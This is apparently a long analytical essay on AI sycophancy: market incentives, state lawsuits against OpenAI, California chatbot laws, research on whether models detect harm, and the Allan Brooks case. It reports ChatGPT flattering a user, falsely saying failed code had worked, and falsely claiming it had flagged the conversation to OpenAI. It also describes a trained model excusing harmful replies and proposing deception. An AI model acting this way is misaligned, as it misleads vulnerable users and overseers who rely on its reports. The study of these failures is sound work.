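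The protest shows that some people wanted GPT-4o very much, but not how many. The 0.1% figure probably understates demand, because only paying customers could choose the model. It is also hard to tell what the protesters wanted, because GPT-4o was warm as well as sycophantic, and someone who misses a familiar, friendly voice may not miss having every plan praised. The company had also removed the model abruptly, which would have upset some users regardless of how the model behaved.

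Only four months earlier, OpenAI's most vocal users had complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. The company therefore faces demand for both candour and comfort. Offering a choice of personalities is a reasonable response if "friendly" changes only the tone, but it would be a poor one if the friendly version also stopped mentioning that nobody has measured the inventor's savings. The experiments with warm models showed that training for warmth can have that kind of effect.

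### Customers, courts and laws

Business customers give AI companies a reason to make their systems accurate. A firm that pays for working software loses money if the system accepts an engineer's mistake. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business markets. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) says that Anthropic's reported annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's models did well on some tests of sycophancy, but neither article says that this won the company customers. Businesses have little reason to check how a coding tool would respond to someone's marriage problems, so their demands may do more to reduce agreement with false claims than to reduce undue praise.

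Lawsuits address more personal harms. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. According to People's Daily's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. They also say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

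*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". The company mentioned parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. The quoted reply does not address the claim that ChatGPT is too agreeable. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, and Florida and British Columbia sued it earlier in the year.

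The states are suing under consumer protection law, so they may be able to win by proving that OpenAI misled people about safety. The court might not have to decide how agreeable a chatbot is allowed to be. The money at stake could still be large enough to change a company's behaviour. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

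Laws on companion chatbots mostly deal with other dangers. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law does not prohibit chatbots from praising bad plans, and legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have restricted features that encourage heavier use.

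California's legislature passed a bill that came closer, Assembly Bill 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of putting validation ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. It would not have protected an adult inventor. The governor vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that it might effectively ban minors from using such chatbots at all.

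### Whether companies have a reason to fix the problem

Companies have more incentive to make their systems less sycophantic than critics sometimes suggest. They have reason to remove flattery that users notice and dislike, and OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days of complaints. They also have increasing reason to prevent harms that lead to lawsuits. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 although it was less validating, and kept it as the default despite users' protests.

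The incentive is much weaker when users do not notice the problem. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the farewells and asked them to rate, on a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using an app that sent it. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the chatbot grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after "one more thing", the most effective message in the earlier experiment. People recognised "one more thing" as more manipulative than a neutral message, but their intention to quit was not significantly different. A company guided by cancellations would therefore drop the arm-grabbing message and keep "one more thing".

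Quiet agreement with a bad plan is likely to go unpunished in the same way. The inventor may pay for the system while working on the device for a year, and appear in the usage figures as a loyal customer. If the money runs out and the inventor cancels, the company sees one lost customer and cannot tell that its system's advice was part of the reason.

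## What a system can recognise about the harm it causes

The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that a chat system lacks the information or the self-knowledge to notice when it is harming someone. Recognition here means the ability to tell that its answers are harming the user, whether or not this involves anything like awareness. A system could recognise four things, each of which requires different information. In the inventor's case, it could know that praising untested plans is bad for people. It could notice that this inventor is sleeping badly and running out of money. It could identify last night's reply as flattery. Or it could work out that three weeks of its replies have left the inventor more certain and more isolated.

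| What the system would recognise | What it would need | Whether it has this |
|---|---|---|
| A type of answer is harmful in general | Knowledge of what such answers do to people | Largely, from its training text |
| This user shows signs of risk | The user's own account, including earlier messages | Often, if the user mentions the signs |
| Its own answer is sycophantic | The answer it would have given if the user had wanted something else | Not directly, though it can try to reconstruct it |
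| Its answers have harmed this user over weeks | How the user was before, how the user is now, and what else could explain the change | Rarely |

### Knowing which answers are harmful

Researchers use language models to judge whether answers are harmful. Claude models did the rating in the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, and Williams and colleagues used a language model to filter harmful conversations out of their training data. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models' judgments agree with people's. They turned 16 case descriptions of patients with delusions or hallucinations into messages a user might send, and collected replies from four models. Two people and three other models then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the delusion and whether it failed to suggest professional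 help.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two people agreed with each other at 0.80. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75 against the verdicts those two settled on together, and the weakest model scored 0.56. The best model therefore came close to human agreement, though the comparison covered only 64 replies.

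Messages from real conversations seem harder to judge. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to look for 16 behaviours in chatbot messages, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest. The model's labels matched human labels 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57.

A model can also be good at judging harmful answers and still give them. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to grade simulated conversations for safety, and its grades agreed well with people's (0.72 to 0.82 on a scale similar to kappa). Another version, tested as a chatbot, confirmed delusions in more than half of its replies to deluded users. The two versions had different post-training, so this is not quite one system breaking its own rules, but it suggests that a model's skill as a judge is weak evidence of how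 it will behave in conversation.

Experts disagree on some points about what a good answer is, so a model could follow one standard perfectly and fail another. Reese and colleagues mark a reply down if it challenges the user's delusion, because the user may then look for more reasons to believe it. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, treat refusing to challenge psychotic beliefs as helping to build them.

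### Noticing that this user is in trouble

To test whether chatbots notice trouble, Aquilina and colleagues had a language model play 30 invented users. Over 16 turns, each user moved from small talk to thoughts of harming themselves or others. In one version of each conversation, the user also had a delusion, such as believing that the AI was sentient. When the researchers told chatbots to assess the user's distress before replying, the chatbots rated it as moderate in 94–100% of the last four turns of conversations without a delusion and 88–99% of those with one. The delusion did little to hide the distress, but some chatbots recognised it and then did nothing about it.

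The four openly available models in the study were much less consistent at detecting the delusions themselves. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number up to 1, ranged from 0.33 to 0.87. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns in which the user was distressed but not deluded as delusional.

The two proprietary models did far better without any instruction to assess the user. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns. In one set of conversations with deluded users, Claude Haiku 4.5 pointed 67% of them to help at the first turn with mild distress. This is strong evidence that capable models can notice clear signs of risk. But real people may describe their troubles less clearly, and Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated messages are stylised.

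Sterna and colleagues studied a slower decline. They sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The imagined user began by mentioning stress at work and asking about online privacy. On day 3 he reported losing sleep over the thought of being watched, and by day 10 he was asking whether coordinated efforts were targeting people like him. Four trained raters judged when each model first treated the messages as signs of a possible mental health problem.

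| First recognition | Models |
|---|---|
| Days 3–7 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Instant |
| Day 14 | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
| Days 21–26 | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Never | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Earlier recognition is not always better. The researchers criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for telling the user on day 3 to stop using the chatbot and see a professional, arguing that unusual experiences sometimes pass and that a person may first need reassurance. The four models that never raised the problem may still have detected it, since their replies changed over the month, with less factual explanation and more psychological interpretation. The raters could judge only what the models wrote. Each model had only one conversation, so a second run might have produced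 different dates of recognition.

### Detection in long conversations

*DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, found that models responded worse when given more of a conversation, even though the extra messages contained more evidence about the user. The study took conversations from 18 people who had suffered psychological harm and had newer models write the next reply at various points. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with up to 20 messages of history, and 41.1% of the time with another 350 earlier messages. An extra 100 messages also raised the rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion, by about four percentage points. This increase remained after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

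These figures measure what the models wrote, so a model may have detected the danger and still responded badly. The conversation history also came from other chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, which had already gone along with the user. A more careful model might never have let the exchange reach that point. Still, giving a model more of the record does not guarantee a better response.

A model's standards may also change during a conversation. The earlier study of chat logs by Moore and colleagues cites an experiment in which models answered a moral dilemma differently after ten rounds of discussion. If the inventor's arguments change what the system counts as a reasonable risk, it may judge the twentieth evening more leniently than the first.

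Developers can reduce the decline. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, describes OpenAI's own tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. Pointing out the trend to the model may also help. In an experiment described in *AI Psychosis* (2026), the user's delusion-related language increased much less over the conversation when the model's replies took account of a running score of that language.

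### Telling its own flattery from sound advice

Suppose the system tells the inventor that the plan is strong. That reply is sycophantic if the system would have called the same plan weak for someone who hoped to be talked out of it. The evidence that it is sycophantic therefore lies partly in a conversation that never took place. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, base a measure on this comparison. They ask a model the same yes-or-no question twice, with the user leaning towards "yes" once and towards "no" once, and calculate over many questions

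score = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards no)

A score of 0 means the user's leaning makes no difference. If 50% of the model's answers are yes in the first case and 5% are yes in the second, the score is 1.

Someone who sees only one answer cannot make this comparison and has to look for clues in the wording. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tested how useful such clues are. They asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, kept the topics on which a model gave a firm opinion, and asked again after the user had stated the opposite preference. The models reversed their opinions in 5% to 56% of cases. The researchers then gave detectors single answers and had them pick out the reversals.

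A detector that guessed at random would score a reversal above a non-reversal 50% of the time. Two small language models without special training did so 54% and 59% of the time on average, and the best trained detector did so 70% of the time. Detectors did worse on answers from models they had not been trained on. The task was harder in this test than it would be for a chat system, because the detectors could not see the user's message and the researchers had told the models not to mention the user's preference. The language models used as judges were also weak by current standards.

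Larger models used as judges agree more about how sycophantic an answer is than about what kind of sycophancy it shows. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 5,000 answers, and their sycophancy scores correlated at 0.95. But each chose the correct category out of five only about 58% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Agreement between judges also doesn't establish what counts as sycophancy. Li and colleagues point out that the same words can be good support in one context and harmful reinforcement in another, so someone has to define the boundary before a detector can apply it.

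A system can try to consider what it would have answered if the user had leaned the other way. Bhalla and Gligorić gave models ten worked examples of this. On debate questions where the user sounded certain, the examples reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1.40 means that the model said yes about 25 times as often when the user leaned towards yes. Telling models not to be sycophantic worked less well and made some of them more sycophantic. The worked examples also made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to resist the user's view, resist it more.

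This is the most promising result on self-recognition, but it covers only one-word answers to public controversies. For the inventor's plan, the system would have to imagine many evenings with a different user. It may also have no honest assessment to compare a flattering reply with. Shapira and colleagues found that models deferred to a user's false claim about as much when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would, which suggests that such an assessment is often missing.

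### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for sycophancy inside a model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the total. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had abandoned a correct answer because the user objected. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the best probe was right 99.6% of the time. It may have relied partly on the wording, since models that give way often apologise.

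The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model knows when it is being sycophantic. The researchers supplied the labels and trained the probe, and the model never receives the probe's output. The activations may contain a pattern that correlates with sycophancy without any later step of the computation using it.

To test which signals matter, the researchers changed the model's activations along the directions their probes had found. In Llama 3.2, changing selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, cut the rate of abandoning correct answers from 51.7% to 25.0%. Using the same method elsewhere in the model cut it to about 44%, no better than random changes. In Gemma, probes in those other places had been at least 97% accurate, but changing the activations there slightly raised the rate. Many of the places where probes could detect sycophancy were therefore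 poor places to reduce it. Even the result for attention heads shows only that something in them influences the answer. A model that used the signal to recognise sycophancy would have to correct itself or warn the user, and these models had kept giving in.

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) looked for an earlier cause of sycophancy in what models infer about the user. They call these inferences "assumptions", without implying that models hold beliefs. They asked models to describe what the user probably wanted. When users asked for personal advice or described personal conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions was "seeking validation". Changing the activations linked to such assumptions made Llama models either more or less validating. In long transcripts from people who had suffered delusional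 spirals, GPT-4o and Gemini increasingly inferred that the user wanted support as the conversation went on.

These inferences may often be wrong. Cheng and colleagues showed people messages phrased to invite reassurance. Participants thought the writer mainly wanted reassurance or comfort 94% of the time when the message was addressed to another person, but expected such support only 58% of the time when they imagined sending it to an AI. A system that recognises that empty praise does harm could therefore still validate the inventor because it misreads what the inventor wants. Models did not correct the problem by stating what they thought the user wanted, and in some cases they became more sycophantic after doing so.

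### What models say about themselves

The inventor could ask the system whether it tends to flatter people, but the answer would be useful only if models can describe their own behaviour accurately. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine behavioural evaluations, including one on sycophancy. For the sycophancy evaluation, they measured how often each model dropped a correct answer under pressure in different academic subjects, and asked the model to predict those rates.

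The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual rates, averaged across models. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean the predictions were no use for telling which situations were worse.

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.37 |
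| The same model and questions, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than at predicting that of AI systems in general, and other models' predictions about themselves were at least as informative about a model's behaviour as its own. The frontier models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not significantly better at describing themselves than smaller ones, though the results don't rule out a small improvement. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about "you". For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

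Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is because a model computes each reply from the current prompt, and no single computation contains its rate of giving in across thousands of prompts. It can learn from its training text how AI assistants tend to behave, but that text does not describe its own habits. Showing models their measured record helped them predict their own behaviour, but an outside model with the same record predicted it better. Training models on their record improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

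The study examined how models describe their general tendencies, so a model that describes itself inaccurately might still recognise a particular flattering reply when shown it. But if the system tells the inventor that it never flatters anyone, the inventor has very little reason to believe it.

### Harm that builds up over weeks

A doctor who hears only whether patients enjoyed their visits, and never whether they recovered, could practise for thirty years and get steadily better at pleasant appointments without finding out which reassurances were mistakes. The doctor might reassure two patients with chest pain, one of whom turns out to have a pulled muscle while the other dies of a heart attack a month later. If both enjoyed the visit, the doctor gets the same feedback in each case.

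A chat system is in much the same position, since it receives what people type but rarely any information about what they did next. A contented message is evidence that the system helped only if contentment is more common among people it has helped than among people it has harmed. If 80% of users in each group sound content, a contented message doesn't change the odds of harm. Real approval may be an even worse guide, since Claude conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings.

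Some harms may never appear in the text. Morrin and colleagues, most of them doctors, say that effects such as compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people can build up even when no single message looks unsafe. They argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, because two people can write similar things in very different states and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They want researchers to gather information that a chat system normally doesn't receive, by asking users after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and by following up on their sleep and behaviour.

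Memory across conversations weakens the comparison with the doctor. If the inventor says in March that the savings will last a year and in June that the rent is late, a system with access to both remarks can detect that something has gone wrong. But this works only if the inventor comes back and mentions the rent, and the system has stored the earlier remark and connects the two. Even a complete record would not show whether the inventor would have resigned anyway.

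There is little direct evidence on how well memory works for this purpose. *DelusionEval* did not test memory features. In the closest experiment, by Sterna and colleagues, ten of 15 models took at least three weeks to recognise the user's decline or never did. The form of the memory may also matter. When Aquilina and colleagues had chatbots summarise the conversation before each reply, the odds that they would point the user to help fell by 39%. The researchers suggest that the summaries repeated the delusion. A memory made of similar summaries could record that the inventor has a revolutionary device but leave out that nobody has measured it.

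The record also includes the system's own past agreement with the user. In the same study, the longer a chatbot had gone without questioning a deluded user's premises, the less likely it was to intervene (a correlation of −0.44). Aquilina and colleagues call this build-up of unchallenged premises "narrative debt", though they present it as a hypothesis. If they are right, a system whose record contains three weeks of agreeing with the inventor may be less likely to raise a doubt than one reading the plan for the first time.

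### Whether a system needs to see the outcome

A critic of this comparison can reply that doctors learn to recognise risks in medical school. A doctor who knows that chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack does not need to hear about the death to know that the patient needed tests. Similarly, a capable model has learned from a vast amount of text about failed businesses, debt and regret, so it can predict that resigning to develop an unmeasured device is risky without following the inventor for a year.

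This objection succeeds against much of the third premise. Many serious harms can be recognised from the request itself, and the results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show that some models respond well to clear signs of danger without feedback about what happened to the user. When such a system praises the inventor's plan, the cause is more likely to be a failure to use the information it had, or training that rewarded praise, than a lack of information.

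Prediction works less well when the harm depends on facts the user leaves out. If the inventor doesn't mention a large debt or a partner who objects, the system will be judging a safer plan than the real one. People also respond differently to encouragement. It may help a timid inventor arrange a useful test but push a reckless one into resigning, and both may describe themselves as cautious. Medical knowledge came from following patients, but chat systems are new, and far less is known about how months of agreeable conversation affect different people.

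To predict the effect of many evenings of conversation, a system would also need to predict its own future replies. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that it would have to rely on a general picture of AI assistants that understates its own faults. If its predictions about people are wrong, users' approval may not correct them. For example, a system that wrongly infers that the inventor wants reassurance will give it, and the inventor may well enjoy it.

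The third premise therefore holds mainly for harm that builds up slowly or outside the conversation. A capable system can work out on the first evening that resigning is a gamble, but it cannot tell on the twentieth that the inventor has stopped seeing friends unless the inventor mentions it.

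## Whether a system that detects harm says so and stops

The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that training rewards a system for carrying on even when it notices harm. Such a system might detect that the inventor's savings are nearly gone and praise the plan anyway. To avoid the harm, it would have to tell the inventor that its earlier answers were wrong and then answer differently. An admission alone would not help, and might even lead the inventor to trust the system more.

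*AI-Induced Psychosis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of advanced AI, states the premise directly. It says that ChatGPT and Claude readily agree that they should not drive people towards psychosis, but that there is a gap between understanding which actions are good and "being animated to perform good actions". However, a model that can state the rule may still break it because it has not noticed that the rule applies to the current conversation. That would be a failure of recognition, which supports premise 3. Evidence for premise 4 has to show that the system had noticed, or would have noticed if nothing had got in the way.

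### Reasoning that excuses the answer

Many models can write out their reasoning before they reply, which might show whether they notice harm. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' ratings in their therapy setting, where 10% of the users rewarded encouragement to do harm. They then compared the model's reasoning about the same user with a background suggesting that the user was gullible and with one suggesting that the user was independent.

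The researchers wanted to know whether reasoning would stop the model from giving harmful replies, for example by bringing up the dangers of drug abuse. It almost never did. The model nearly always justified a harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes only by misreading the user's situation, even in cases the researchers had written to make this as hard as possible. Quite often it proposed deceiving users for their own benefit. When the researchers asked it afterwards to justify its harmful replies, it described them as harmless.

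The model had not written any reasoning during training, so nobody had rewarded these excuses. Williams and colleagues speculate that the model learned to give users justifications and then carried the habit into its private reasoning. If so, premise 4 is slightly wrong, because training changed the judgment that the model wrote down rather than leaving it with a sound judgment that it then ignored. An inventor who told such a system to think hard before answering might get only the same bad advice with better arguments.

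Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer. The excuses could just be text that fits a reply the model was already likely to give. The researchers also did not count how often these patterns occurred, and the patterns come from one small model. They do show that a developer cannot assume an answer will be kind because the reasoning before it was.

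### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lived near Toronto and had no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated *New York Times* investigation, follows the next 21 days. Brooks spent 300 hours in the conversation and wrote 90,000 words, while ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

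When Brooks remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Together they developed a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT said the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. It wrote real programs to try this and, when they achieved little, falsely told Brooks that they had worked. It then urged him to warn the authorities and drafted the messages. Almost nobody replied. ChatGPT said this was because the findings were so serious, and added that at least one security agency was probably watching him. Brooks was skipping meals and sleeping little, and his work suffered.

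He had doubts throughout. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after he described the work to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it admitted that the discovery was not real. The mathematics was the same as when ChatGPT had last called it sound, but Brooks no longer believed in it.

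To test whether other systems would have done better than ChatGPT, the journalists gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from the conversation and had them write the next reply. Both answered much as ChatGPT had, whichever point in the conversation they started from. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and had not eaten that day, both models encouraged him to eat but also confirmed his breakthroughs. They recognised a sign of trouble and responded to it, but continued to support the belief that was causing it. The journalists conclude that Gemini had helped Brooks because it received the whole story in a single message instead of one piece at a time.

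It is hard to say how much ChatGPT contributed to Brooks's state. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation saw signs of a manic episode and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagrees about the cannabis, and his therapist did not consider him psychotic.

Other users have asked ChatGPT for the truth and received reassurance. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how ChatGPT sent Micky Small to a beach to meet a soulmate it had invented. Small asked whether the woman was really coming, and ChatGPT said it was "absolutely sure". Chad Nicholls spent six months on an AI therapy product that kept failing its tests, and says ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that it was real.

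### The report that ChatGPT did not make

Once Brooks understood what had happened, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later said it had submitted several critical flags. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT claimed to have triggered an alert manually, in addition to an automatic one (Wilkins, *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*).

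None of this was true. ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether OpenAI's own systems had flagged anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript with Brooks's permission, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability.

The false report looks like another pleasing answer, since Brooks wanted to hear that somebody would act and ChatGPT told him so. This could easily be worse than saying nothing, because a user who believes that staff are reviewing the case may stop trying to reach them. Brooks kept trying, and OpenAI's support team sent him mostly generic replies, including advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him, before an agent acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards".

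Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and published earlier that year. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of the ChatGPT messages Adler checked as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was special. These figures would be more informative alongside the rates for ordinary conversations, since the classifiers may also flag a lot of harmless encouragement. Still, anyone at OpenAI who had seen such results for a conversation this long would have had good reason to read it.

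ChatGPT and OpenAI failed in different ways. ChatGPT reassured Brooks against the evidence, faked results and invented a report. OpenAI gave it no way to make a real report, answered Brooks's complaints badly and, as Adler told Nolan, left its classifiers "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". If they had been connected, the classifiers could have alerted staff even if ChatGPT had detected nothing, whereas a candid model could have warned only Brooks. OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the system treats people in distress. Adler proposes several remedies and does not think the problems are intrinsic to AI.

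### Why a confession proves little

ChatGPT's eventual admission to Brooks was correct, but a system that tends to agree with its users will also tend to agree when they accuse it. Suppose 1,000 users accuse a system of harming them, and it has harmed 100 of them. If it confesses to 90 of those 100 and to 80% of the other 900, it makes 90 true confessions and 720 false ones. A user who hears a confession then has an 11% chance of having been harmed (90 out of 810), barely more than the 10% chance before the confession. If the system confessed to only 10% of the unharmed users, a confession would raise the chance to 50%.

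Chatbots' claims about themselves seem to vary with what users believe about them. According to Stanford's summary of a study of chat logs by Moore and colleagues, the chatbot was 2.3 times as likely to misrepresent its sentience when the user had treated it as a person. When Williams and colleagues confronted their trained model about treating vulnerable users differently, it either refused to continue or admitted the practice and defended it. The admission was true, but to learn whether it was informative, researchers would also need to accuse a model that treats everyone alike and see whether it confesses too.

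A better test would use conversations that independent reviewers had judged clearly harmful or clearly helpful, each with two alternative endings. The user's last message would be either "You are harming me, aren't you?" or "You are good for me, aren't you?" Everything before that message is identical, so over many repetitions any difference between the answers must come from the question. The table gives invented figures for how often each of three systems tells the user that it is doing harm.

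| System | Harmful conversation, user accuses | Harmful conversation, user praises | Helpful conversation, user accuses | Helpful conversation, user praises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Resists leading questions | 5% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Judges the conversation | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

A tester who only accused the systems of harm, and only in harmful conversations, would rank the agreeable system above the reliable one. Only the third system's answers depend on what happened to the user.

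A reliable answer would also be specific. Whichever question the inventor asked, the system might reply that on Tuesday it had called the savings proven when nobody had measured them, and that it could not tell from the conversation how things were at home. The tester should then let the conversation continue. If the inventor next asks for a letter to investors and the system repeats the claimed savings, it has admitted its mistake but is still making it.

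### Leading questions in 106 models

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) reports a similar experiment, though it concerned users' decisions and not the system's own conduct. Parikh asked 106 models about 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as which job offer to take, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The questions covered both options in each choice, so a model's own preference could not explain the results. The table shows how the wording changed the average rate of agreement.

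| How the user asks | Models that agree, on average |
|---|---|
| "Is the startup the better choice?" | 48% |
| "The startup is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "The startup is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on the startup. Is it the better choice?" | about 72% |

A sycophantic model should agree more when the user adds "right?", and several older models did, but newer ones tended to agree less. In five of the six model families that Parikh followed over time, adding the tag had roughly no effect or increased agreement in the oldest versions, and reduced it in the newest. Newer models may have learned to agree less with users who seek agreement, but they still gave way when the user stated a preference without the tag. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with 48% of the neutral questions, 20% of those ending in "right?" and about 96% of those in which the user had already settled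 on the option.

Of the 106 models, 103 also agreed more with tentative users than with confident ones. Part of this gap may be reasonable, since "maybe" can mean only that the option might be better. The gap shrank but remained when Parikh reworded the questions to limit that reading. In four openly available series of models, post-training produced the gap. Parikh found none after pre-training and a clear one in the finished models.

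These results make a model's denials of harm weaker evidence, as well as its confessions. A recent model might reject "You are harming me, aren't you?" because of its phrasing, yet agree when a worried user writes "Maybe you are harming me?" Parikh notes that a model that consistently discounted leading questions would give the same answer however the user phrased them, and none of the 106 did.

The choices were minor and had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show how models respond when the conversation contains clear evidence of harm. A model that answered "no" could also have been refusing to choose. The average effect of "right?" almost disappeared when the neutral question used for comparison named both options, but the difference between "right?" and "maybe?" held in all three wordings that Parikh tried.

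### Going along with what the user assumes

A model may also stay silent about harm because it accepts the assumptions behind a request, as cooperative listeners usually do. Linguists call this accommodation. If the inventor asks how to word a resignation letter, for example, the request presupposes that resigning is the right thing to do. People balance accommodation with epistemic vigilance, which means checking whether a claim is plausible and its source reliable. A model that accommodates too readily could have all the information it needed to object to the plan and still not use it, because nobody asked whether the plan was good.

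This would explain why, in the tests by Botas and colleagues, every model deferred more when the user merely assumed a doubtful claim in a request than when the user discussed the claim openly. It is also a milder explanation than premise 4, because the model may have learned from ordinary text that people rarely interrupt a request to dispute its assumptions, without having learned that staying silent is rewarded. Training on approval could still strengthen the habit.

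Accommodation cannot fully explain the Brooks case, because Brooks asked whether his discovery was real. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the *Times* journalists, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever has already happened in the scene. After days of dialogue about a world-changing discovery, advice to sleep and talk to a friend would have fitted the scene poorly. Brooks asked ChatGPT his question during that dialogue, but he gave Gemini only an outline of the story.

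### Models that speak up

If a conversation keeps a model from saying something it could say, changing the prompt should sometimes get the model to say it. Gemini's answer to Brooks is one example. In another, Bhalla and Gligorić's worked examples nearly eliminated Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to side with the user on debate questions. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a similar approach to parasocial relationships, one-sided attachments like those people form with celebrities. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 read a conversation turn by turn and decide whether it was becoming parasocial. They conclude that models prone to forming such relationships also seem able to detect them.

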